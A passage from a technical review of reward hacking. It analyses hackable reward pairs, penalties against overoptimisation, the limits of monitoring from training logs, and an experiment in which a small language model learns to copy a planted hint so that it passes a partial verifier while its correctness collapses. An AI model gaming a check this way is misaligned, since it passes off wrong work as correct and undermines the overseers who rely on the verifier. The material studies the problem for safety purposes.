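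The KL penalty on moving away from the starting model doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Kwa and colleagues show that if the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly as the starting model does, but very occasionally produces an enormously overrated output. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a policy.

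To test whether real rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, partly by scoring 16,000 texts that a language model had generated. The scores looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous.

They also note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and a verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1 meets that condition. Best-of-n sampling against such a verifier doesn't change the expected share of hacks among passing outputs, because they all get the same score. Suppose 20 per cent of a policy's outputs are right and pass, while another 5 per cent are wrong and pass. Once at least one candidate has passed, a random choice among those that passed is right 80 per cent of the time and a hack 20 per cent of the time, whether there were ten candidates or ten thousand.

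A bounded score also does not limit the harm. The sorting routine that deletes a file would still score 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that a measure without extreme values could still be dangerous if the goal has a long tail of very bad values, because the discrepancy between the two would then have a long tail too.

### When the difference depends on the target

The assumption that T and D are independent is the hardest to defend. It fails for a verifier that accepts or rejects, because D can equal 1 only when the output misses the target.

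Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the normal distributions but let the goal and the discrepancy vary together. If c is the covariance of T and D, the share of a high score that comes from the target is, with an exact grader,

(Var(T) + c) / (Var(T) + Var(D) + 2c).

This is negative if c is below −Var(T), and selection then does harm. Suppose Var(T) is 1, Var(D) is 4 and c is −1.5. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an expected target value of −0.89, which is worse than a random choice. But the score and the target would already have a correlation of −0.35 among unselected candidates, and a designer who checked a few of them would have dropped the specification. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the target varies more than the discrepancy. As long as the target and the discrepancy are jointly normal, a score that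 is a good guide to the target at the start cannot become harmful under stronger selection.

If the target T and the discrepancy D are not jointly normal, selecting for higher scores can stop raising the target, even if D averages zero at every value of T. Kwa and colleagues give a small example in which T is standard normal. When T lies between −1 and 1, D is normal with variance 4, and otherwise D is zero. The specification therefore matches the target exactly for unusually good or bad candidates but can be far off for mediocre ones. A candidate with no discrepancy needs a T of at least 6 to score 6, which occurs about once in a billion draws. A mediocre candidate with T near 1 needs a D of only about 5, which has a probability of about 6 in 1,000. So nearly all the highest scorers are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the expected target value as selection gets stricter.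 The limit should be 1, because mediocre candidates with T near 1 need the smallest D to reach a high score. Either way, stricter selection eventually stops raising the expected target value, which levels off at a modest level even though neither T nor D is heavy-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse example, in which the discrepancy has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. As selection gets stronger, more of the selected cases come from the thickest tail, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

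The experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest that real discrepancies between a proxy and the true reward do not behave like independent normal noise. To avoid paying for human labels, they treated one large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimized outputs against the smaller models' scores, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling with n as high as 60,000. The true reward rose at first and later fell, which independent normal noise cannot cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Because Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the models they tested, they think the likely cause is dependence between error and true value.

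This evidence applies to exact graders only by analogy. The large model's verdict was the truth by definition, so the whole discrepancy in the experiment was e, and an exact grader would have removed it. The mismatch between labels and what people intend, which is D, is a second source of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues name but leave out of their set-up.

Training can make the problem worse than selection does, because best-of-n sampling only picks from a pool of outputs, while training changes the pool. A policy can learn to reliably produce outputs with a large D, just as it can learn to produce outputs that trigger the stable errors of a learned grader.

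Selecting the candidate with the highest measure can be enough to produce a poor result, even when the measure has no noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this with a simulated recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer what the system has already shown. The goal and the measure used the same noiseless formula for the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. They differed in one number, which made the measure assume that the user's tastes would drift more slowly than they did. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the goal and the measure had a correlation of 0.8. The best system reached 56,539 on the goal, while the system with the highest measure scored 61,099 on the measure and only 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems.

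## When a specification can be optimised without harm to the target

A designer can optimise an imperfect specification without harming the target if every change that raises the score either raises the target or leaves it unchanged. Skalse and colleagues found pairs of rewards with this property when the learner has only a few policies to choose from, but proved that no non-trivial pairs remain once it can adjust its behaviour freely.

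### Hackable pairs

Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total it earns under another. The two reward functions form a hackable pair if some two policies π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that the rewards rank them in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are available. Ties do no harm, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score even though the true reward separates them.

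Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 0, 0] counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on this proxy, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0. The true rewards are 1 and 2, so the proxy and the true reward rank the two options in opposite orders, which makes them a hackable pair.

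The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, the gap is at least 1. The kitchen is worth only 1, so the lower-scoring set can at most tie on the true reward.

A proxy can also include every room but treat them all as equal in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting clean rooms is safe, because more clean rooms are always worth more than fewer. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the count fails because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

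The safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. If the robot can also act at random, a proxy and true reward that were a safe pair can become hackable. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the first.

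### Why freedom to adjust removes the safe proxies

Expected reward is a weighted sum, much as a bill is the sum of quantities times prices. Let F(s, a) be the average number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if the designer discounts future reward. Then

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) · R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The policy determines the visit counts F, and the reward function determines the price R of each visit. J is therefore linear in the visit counts.

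Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies that earn the same reward lie on a flat surface, with higher reward on one side and lower reward on the other. Two such surfaces pass through each policy's point, one for the proxy and one for the true reward. If they cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where the proxy is higher than at the point and the true reward is lower. Any policy in that wedge forms a hackable comparison with the policy at the point.

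The wedge is sure to contain a policy if the available policies fill a region around the point. Mathematicians call a set open if, along with each member, it includes everything sufficiently close to that member. Here this means that the learner can make any small adjustment to its action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must rank all the policies in the set identically. (A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same score.)

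The proof starts with any two policies that tie on the first reward. It shrinks the differences between these policies and some policy inside the open set until it has two nearby stand-ins that the learner can adopt. Because J is linear, the stand-ins also tie on the first reward. If the surfaces for the two rewards crossed at an angle there, the wedge between them would contain a policy that made the pair hackable. The surfaces must therefore coincide, so the stand-ins tie on the second reward too and, by linearity, so do the original policies. Two rewards that agree on every tie and never reverse a ranking must rank all policies in the same order.

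The theorem still applies if a designer considers only good policies, on the grounds that training is unlikely to end at a terrible one. This is because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best score also contains an open set. The theorem applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies for the same reason.

A finite list of policies is different, because the wedge may fall in a gap between their points and be empty. Skalse and colleagues originally stated that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list with at least two different sets of visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition, which is that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Under that condition, for any reward function there is a non-trivial second one that is unhackable with respect to it and ranks the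 policies differently.

The case of two policies, which always lie on a line, shows why the correction matters. A second reward can rank them the same way as the first, the opposite way, or equally, and none of these rankings gives a useful unhackable proxy.

To prove the theorem, Skalse and colleagues gradually turn the first reward function into its negative. Every strict ranking has reversed by the end, so at some point a strict ranking must first become a tie. Stopping there gives a reward function with a new tie and no reversals. If the visit counts lie on a line, all the rankings become ties at once, but otherwise some path from the first reward function to its negative avoids this.

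The theorem doesn't guarantee that a designer can choose which distinction between policies to drop. In one example with four deterministic policies, a reward function can give the two worst policies equal value and keep the rest in order, but no non-trivial reward function can give the middle two equal value without changing the order elsewhere.

### A pass/fail check that makes no mistakes

To apply this to a verifier, we can treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. With R and c as before, J_R is the share of answers the verifier accepts, and J_c is the share that meets the target. We assume the verifier is exact for its specification.

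Policy A passes 60 per cent of the time, always with wrong answers that the specification accepts. Policy B passes 50 per cent of the time, always with correct answers. A therefore scores higher than B under the verifier (0.6 against 0.5) but lower under the target (0 against 0.5). This reversal makes the specification and the target a hackable pair, even though the verifier applied the written condition correctly to every answer.

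The two rewards can conflict even between similar policies that both score very well. One policy's answers might be 98 per cent correct, 1 per cent errors that the verifier accepts and 1 per cent errors that it rejects. If those shares are 97, 2.5 and 0.5 per cent for a second policy, its pass rate is higher, at 99.5 per cent rather than 99, but its share of correct answers is one percentage point lower.

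With rewards of 0 and 1, the theorem implies that a verifier can be optimised without harm to the target only if it is exact on every prompt where its verdict depends on the answer. If the target c and the verifier's reward R are both non-trivial, they rank all single-answer policies identically only if c = aR + b on each prompt, where a is a positive constant and b may vary between prompts. On a prompt with both accepted and rejected answers, c must therefore be higher for accepted answers than for rejected ones. Since c can only be 0 or 1, it equals R. A single accepted error on such a prompt is enough to make the pair hackable.

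The proof takes two reward functions as given and assumes that the learner receives each without error, so the grader's accuracy is not a variable in it. A better grader can make R match the written specification, but the theorem compares R with c.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover a real language model. Even a network with a trillion parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible thousand-word texts, so it can't make every small change to the probabilities of those texts. The set of policies it can represent therefore contains no open set, and Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise such infinite sets. They give one example with a useful unhackable proxy and one without. This limits the general theorem more than the comparison between A and B, which only requires the network to be able to come close to those two policies.

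### The right reward in the wrong world

Developers sometimes train a policy inside a world model, a learned simulation that predicts what each action will lead to. The reward function may then be exactly what the designer wants, while the predicted consequences are wrong. For example, a robot could correctly receive a reward for carrying a cup across a simulated room, then drop the cup in a real room because the simulation had too much friction.

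*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea of a hackable pair to transition models. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. The paper calls two such models exploitable if, under the same reward function, they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. Its main result, the counterpart of the theorem on rewards, is that if the set of policies contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable whenever they rank the policies differently and neither gives every policy the same return.

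The earlier proof does not apply here because expected reward is not linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy would raise its value under each model. If these directions differ anywhere, some small step improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other. The paper shows that if they agree everywhere in the open set, all the policies have the same ranking under both models.

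The paper shows by counterexample that the existence theorem does not carry over to finite lists of policies. This failure is less worrying than it sounds. In the counterexample, one policy collects the full reward at every step, another collects nothing, and a third always falls between them, so their order is the same under every possible transition model. That is why no useful unexploitable pair exists, and it also means that nothing can be exploited.

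The paper also asks when the disagreements stay small. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of a single action. Let ε be the largest conflict that the designer will tolerate, so that no two policies may exist for which each model prefers a different one by more than ε. This is guaranteed as long as the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

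H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate extends H to only 101 steps. The formula gives the best guarantee possible from δ alone, though a particular pair of models may do much better.

### How much a hackable pair proves

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable when viewed as a proxy for everything its designers value. They caution that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", since their definition requires only that at least one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

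One difficulty with the definition is that it treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low score and a high true value counts against a proxy as much as one with a high score and a low true value. But optimisation is unlikely to find many policies of the first kind. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

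Because the definition is symmetric, it also classes some fairly harmless verifiers as hackable. For example, a checker of mathematical answers might never accept a wrong one but reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. A policy that is right 60 per cent of the time and always writes decimals would score 0, while one that is right 50 per cent of the time and writes fractions would score 0.5. The checker is hackable because moving from the first policy to the second raises the score but lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. Yet with this checker a policy's score never exceeds its accuracy, and a policy that passed every time would be right every time.

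The size of a conflict also doesn't matter under the definition. A pair that ranks two policies in opposite orders is hackable whether the policies differ by a millionth or one is good and the other disastrous. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only differences above some threshold, or weighting each conflict by the chance that optimisation will encounter it. Weighting the conflict between A and B would require knowing how likely training is to reach A.

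### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead examines what happens at the end of optimisation. In its model, a person values L attributes and gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of them. The paper assumes that more of any attribute is always better for the person, and that more of any attribute in the proxy always raises the proxy. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once that resource is fully used, more of one means less of another. The machine optimises until the proxy approaches its highest possible value or grows without bound.

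Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the specification includes.

Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

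Suppose that revenue and quality, the two measured attributes, start at 1 each and the two omitted attributes at 7 each, for a total value of 16, and that nothing can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the measured attributes, total value rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy can still rise after that. It peaks when revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, where total value is only 14.1. Optimising the proxy helped at first, and someone who stopped when all four were at 5 would have been satisfied with it.

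The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for any level of total value, every attribute stays within finite bounds across all the possible states that are at least that good. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. They also prove the converse, so without this condition the harm is not guaranteed. Skalse and colleagues summarise the condition as diminishing returns combined with rising opportunity costs.

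A pass/fail check doesn't fit this model well, because its score has a ceiling. Once a sorting routine passes, making it slower or harder to read doesn't raise its score, so the argument that optimisation pushes omitted attributes to their minimum no longer holds. The result would be more relevant if passing used up a resource that the omitted attributes also needed. For example, if answers had a tight length limit, a clear explanation might compete for space with the work needed to get the answer accepted.

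A proxy can also have a bad optimum because it rewards an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal, an agent can average M/20 per step by never leaving it. If the ordinary state gives no reward and the whole cycle takes more than 20 steps, reaching the real goal averages less. The best policy for the proxy then never finishes the task, like the boat that circled in the lagoon.

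### Comparing with a policy that already works

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. They call a proxy hackable if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true reward than the base policy. A proxy can therefore misrank policies without being hackable, as long as optimising it leaves the designer no worse off than under the base policy.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic on a motorway. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary human drivers, who serve as the base policy, higher speeds correlate with shorter journeys. But the trained cars learned to block a slip road. Traffic on the motorway sped up, which raised the average, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever park on a slip road, so the correlation in ordinary traffic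 did not reveal this problem.

Because the failure lay in behaviour that was rare under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the trained policy for moving away from that policy. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under it. χ² measures how far behaviour has moved. It is the sum, over every state-action pair, of the squared change in how often the pair occurs divided by its frequency under the base policy. The trained policy must not do anything that the base policy never does.

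The bound is informative for a pass/fail check. For example, if 45 per cent of a base policy's answers to one prompt are correct, 5 per cent are errors that the check accepts and 50 per cent are errors that it rejects, the correlation r is about 0.90. The table compares three policies that each pass the check 60 per cent of the time, assuming that answers within each class keep their relative frequencies.

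| New policy | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | χ² | Correct share guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all accepted answers more frequent | 54% | 6% | 40% | 0.04 | 51.3% |
| Adds only accepted errors | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0.22 | 45% |
| Passes only by accepted errors | 0% | 60% | 40% | 6.52 | none |

All three earn the same measured reward, but the second and third have moved further from the base policy because they make answers that used to be rare more common. A penalty on χ² would therefore favour the first. To set the penalty by the theorem, the designer has to estimate r by judging a sample of the base policy's answers against the target without using the verifier.

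Laidlaw and colleagues recommend χ² over the usual KL penalty because it increases much more when rare behaviour becomes common. Raising an answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 adds about 3 to the KL divergence and about 250 to χ². If the answer starts at 1 in a million, the same rise to 1 in 2 adds about 7 and 250,000.

They also recommend measuring the change in the states a policy reaches as well as in the actions it chooses. In a simulation of diabetes treatment whose proxy put weight on the cost of insulin, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They prove that no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. The distinction between states and actions disappears for a language model that answers a single prompt, but they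 expect it to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

The penalties worked well in the experiments. In the traffic simulation, the base policy's true reward was −2,280, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −57,380. Training with a χ² penalty on states and actions raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 reached by training directly on the true reward. In a language model experiment that used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Each penalised result is for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who could not measure the true reward would have had to choose the strength without knowing these results.

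Staying close to the base policy also limits what training can achieve. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation short of perfect, there are environments where some policy is better than the base policy by both rewards, but the bound never guarantees any gain. The χ² penalty is also the same for rare successes and rare errors. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, making that solution common incurs the same penalty as making an equally rare accepted error common.

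The remedy needs a base policy worth staying close to. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried it in four of the same environments with weak reference policies, some of which had learned from only a few demonstrations. Training on the proxy while staying close to these references did worse than their own method, which corrects the proxy using preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and the reference's. (A simulation supplied the preferences.)

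They also prove that the corrected reward and the true reward are unhackable once the trained policy stops changing, assuming among other things that the preferences contain no errors. But this covers only two policies, the trained one and the reference, so it rules out only the possibility that the two rewards rank those policies in opposite orders. In the diabetes simulation, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made the policy worse.

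## What training does with answers that pass and miss the target

When a pair of rewards is hackable, some policy would score higher and do worse, but training may not move towards it. Whether it does depends on how training treats outputs that pass the check and miss the target. Each possible output for a prompt is either correct (G), an accepted error (H) or rejected (N), and these groups have probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N under the policy. The pass rate is then p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share of passing outputs is q = p_H / p.

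We assume for now that the verifier accepts every correct output and always gives the same output the same verdict, as a verifier that applies its specification exactly would.

### The best policy under a penalty

The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. We consider a single prompt and a policy that can give each output any probability.

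Imagine moving a little probability from one accepted output to another. Both earn a reward of 1, so the average reward stays the same. The penalty changes, though, unless the two outputs have the same ratio of new probability to starting probability. At the optimum no such move can reduce the penalty, so all accepted outputs must share one ratio, a. By the same reasoning all rejected outputs share another ratio, b. Moving a small probability ε from a rejected output to an accepted one gains ε in reward and costs βε · log(a/b) in penalty, and these balance when a/b = e^(1/β). The optimal policy is therefore

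π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so the odds of accepted errors (H) to correct outputs (G) don't change. Suppose that 1 per cent of the starting policy's outputs are correct, 4 per cent are accepted errors and 95 per cent are rejected. At the optimum, accepted errors are still four times as common as correct outputs, whatever the value of β.

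| β | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1.0% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 10.0% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 22.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.2 | 17.7% | 70.9% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% |

With β at 0.1, nearly all answers pass, and about 80 per cent of those that pass miss the target. That share was also 80 per cent before training, and the policy is now right 20 times as often. This is not reward hacking under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, which compares the trained policy with the base policy. The verifier's reward and the true reward also rank the rows of the table in the same order, because lowering β raises both. A large hacked share can be a good reason not to deploy a policy, but it is not by itself evidence that training made the policy worse.

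The hacked share can rise sharply across a set of prompts without correctness falling. Suppose two prompts come up equally often. On the first, the policy is correct half the time and never produces an accepted error. On the second, it is never correct, and 1 per cent of its outputs are accepted errors. The hacked share over both prompts starts at 2 per cent. After training with a small β, the policy nearly always passes on both, so the share ends near 50 per cent, while correctness doubles from 25 to about 50 per cent. The odds that a passing answer is a hack have not changed on either prompt. The overall share rises because the pass rate increases far more on the second prompt than on the first.

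Random grading errors behave very differently. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier that accepts a wrong output with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, whatever the output contains. Suppose that ρ₀ is 0.2 and ρ₁ is 0.1. A correct output then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the optimum favours correct outputs. Starting again from 1 correct output in 100, and with β at 0.1, the optimal policy would be correct about 92 per cent of the time. The exact grader in the table accepts only 4 of the 99 wrong outputs and leaves correctness at 20 per cent, because those 4 earn the full reward on every attempt. (As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, the errors of real verifiers can depend on an output's content, and their model then holds only approximately.)

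### When reward rises and correctness falls

Without a penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, even if all its answers are wrong. The path training takes determines which of these policies it approaches. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* studies that path under gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the policy's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, so the pass rate can never fall.

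Correctness can. Since p_G = p(1 − q), its rate of change is

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt.

The first term is what correct outputs gain as more outputs pass, and the second is what they lose as the mix of accepted outputs shifts towards errors. Suppose 60 per cent of outputs pass and half of those are accepted errors. If the pass rate rises by 2 points while the hacked share rises by 1 point, correctness goes up by about 0.4 points. If both rise by 1 point, it goes down by about 0.1 points. The paper proves that a run contains an earlier policy and a later one with higher reward and lower correctness exactly when, at some moment,

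p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

One moment is enough, because the inequality then also holds for a short time afterwards.

To see what moves the hacked share, let z = log(p_H / p_G), which rises and falls with q. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability, so that s_G is the direction in which a small change of parameters makes correct outputs more likely fastest. Under gradient flow,

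dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The paper calls the second term in the brackets hack bias. Training shifts the parameters towards producing accepted errors, in proportion to those errors' share of the accepted outputs, so this term is never negative. If the gradients stay the same, it increases with q.

The first term is correctness-to-hack leakage, which can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose most rejected answers to a maths problem are rambling, correct ones are fairly short, and accepted errors are very short. Learning to be brief then favours the accepted errors most, so the leakage is positive. If instead the rejected answers resemble the accepted errors, say because both skip the working, then learning to show the working favours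 correct answers over both, and the leakage is negative.

The rejected outputs can therefore determine whether hacking grows, even though they receive no reward. The paper shows this with a toy policy that chooses from fixed lists of responses to eight prompts. At the start, two-thirds of its responses passed, the hacked share was 30 per cent and the hack bias was 1.2. Only the features of the rejected responses differed between runs. With a leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. With −1 it rose for longer before falling, and with −3 it rose for as long as the researchers tracked it.

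They also held the leakage at −1 and changed the initial hacked share. At 10 per cent, correctness kept improving. At 30 per cent it improved and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout. The hack bias in this set-up starts at 4q, so it is initially larger than the leakage when q is above a quarter.

### One parameter for each group

The simplest case has one prompt and a policy with one parameter for each group. In a softmax policy, the probability of a group is e^θ for that group's parameter θ, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all three groups. The gradient of the pass rate is then p_G(1 − p) for the correct group's parameter and p_H(1 − p) for the parameter of the accepted errors. Since z is the difference between these two parameters,

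dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

The hacked share grows exactly when q is above one half, meaning that accepted errors outnumber correct outputs. Of the two mechanisms, leakage is always −1 here and hack bias is 2q. Both kinds of accepted output earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever kind comes up more often.

In the example with 1 per cent correct and 4 per cent accepted errors, hacked answers start as more than half of those that pass, so their share grows. The quantity (p_H − p_G)³(1 − p) / (p_G · p_H)² stays constant along the path, which determines how much of the output is correct at each pass rate. The table compares this with the penalised optimum, where the odds between correct and hacked answers never change.

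| Pass rate | Correct if the odds stay fixed | Correct under gradient flow | Hacked share under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| 30% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 90.3% |
| 56% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 93.9% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 19.8% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Correctness more than triples, peaking at about 3.4 per cent. After that, the pass rate keeps rising while correctness falls, so later policies earn more reward than the policy at the peak but are correct less often. Correctness drops below its starting value only when more than about 98 per cent of outputs pass. Reward hacking therefore starts almost at the end of the run if policies are compared with the base policy, but right after the peak if they are compared with the best policy during training.

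If the starting numbers are reversed, so that 4 per cent of outputs are correct and 1 per cent are accepted errors, the outcome also reverses, and about 98 per cent of outputs are correct by the time 99 per cent pass. Both runs use the same flawed specification and a verifier that makes no mistakes.

The threshold of one half depends on all accepted errors sharing a single parameter. If each output had its own parameter, the comparison would be between individual outputs. Suppose the 4 per cent consists of 40 different wrong answers at 0.1 per cent each, and the 1 per cent is a single correct answer. The correct answer is then ten times as common as any one wrong answer and would gradually displace them all. Real language models lie somewhere between these cases, since many outputs share their parameters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses the softmax policy to illustrate a mechanism and does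 not claim that every neural policy behaves this way.

### What the training record cannot show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves three limits on what training logs can reveal to a developer looking for growing errors. These limits hold even when the logs contain every prompt, sampled output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The logs lack only information about correctness from outside the verifier.

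Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list shows how the proofs work. Suppose one client wants [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to become [1, 2, 3, 4] and another wants [1, 3, 4], while the specification requires only that the result contain no repeats and nothing absent from the input. Routines of both kinds pass. If the same policy is trained for each client with the same random choices, the verifier returns the same verdicts and the policies receive the same updates. The two training records are therefore identical, even though every accepted error in one client's run is a correct output in the other's.

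First, a monitor that uses only the run's record cannot distinguish a run with accepted errors from one without them. A third client might be happy with either reading. For that client, this run contains no accepted errors, but its record is the same. The monitor must therefore raise the alarm as often for this client as for a client with many errors, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however long the record is.

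Knowing that errors exist isn't enough to identify them. Suppose a monitor is told that one of the first two readings is wrong and has to label a particular accepted routine. It must give the same label for both clients or, if it guesses at random, use the same probabilities for both. Its chances of error for the two clients add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

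A designer who can't identify the accepted errors also can't reliably make them rarer without making correct outputs rarer. Any change to training that is computed from the record alone will be the same for both clients. If it makes routines that return [1, 3, 4] rarer, it reduces errors for the first client and correct outputs for the second.

These limits apply to guarantees that hold for any target. A particular monitor can still do well on a particular task. A person who notices that an output is an empty list when it should be a sorted one is using knowledge that the record doesn't contain. Audits, in which someone checks a sample of accepted outputs against the target, supply this kind of knowledge, but a verifier that is already exact for its specification can't.

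The same argument applies to the KL penalty, which depends on the policy and its starting point but not on the target. The penalty limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but not whether it rises or falls. Under gradient flow, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the starting pass rate, and the probability of accepted errors stays within √(KL/2) of its starting value. For a policy with a starting pass rate of 5 per cent, these bounds guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points only if β is at least 47.5. At β = 47.5, the optimal policy has a pass rate of 5.1 per cent, so it has learned almost nothing. The bounds are crude, and actual changes may be much smaller.

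### A model that learned to copy the hint

The theory assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that training moves smoothly along an exact gradient. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output. Without that last assumption, correctness can fall for another reason. For example, if the verifier rejects correct answers written as decimals, training makes those answers rarer, and total correctness drops unless accepted correct answers increase by more.

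*Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests whether the predictions hold in ordinary training, with sampled answers and finite steps, using Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and a six-digit sequence to convert. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, then 122112 becomes 211212212112. An answer was correct only if all twelve digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained at least one mistake, so a model that copied the hint would pass with a wrong answer.

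The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions (30 per cent), copied hints (30 per cent) and answers that the verifier would reject (40 per cent). They then trained it for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against the others in its group. Averaged over five runs, the pass rate on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. Accepted errors, the wrong answers that the verifier passed, grew from 56.2 to 97.8 per cent of passing answers. Each measure moved in the same direction in every run. If the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors had stayed at its starting value, as it does at the optimum with a KL penalty, correctness would have risen to about 44 per cent.

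A second mixture, with more correct solutions, more copied hints and fewer rejected answers, gave much the same result. The pass rate rose from 80.5 to 98.8 per cent, while correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 per cent.

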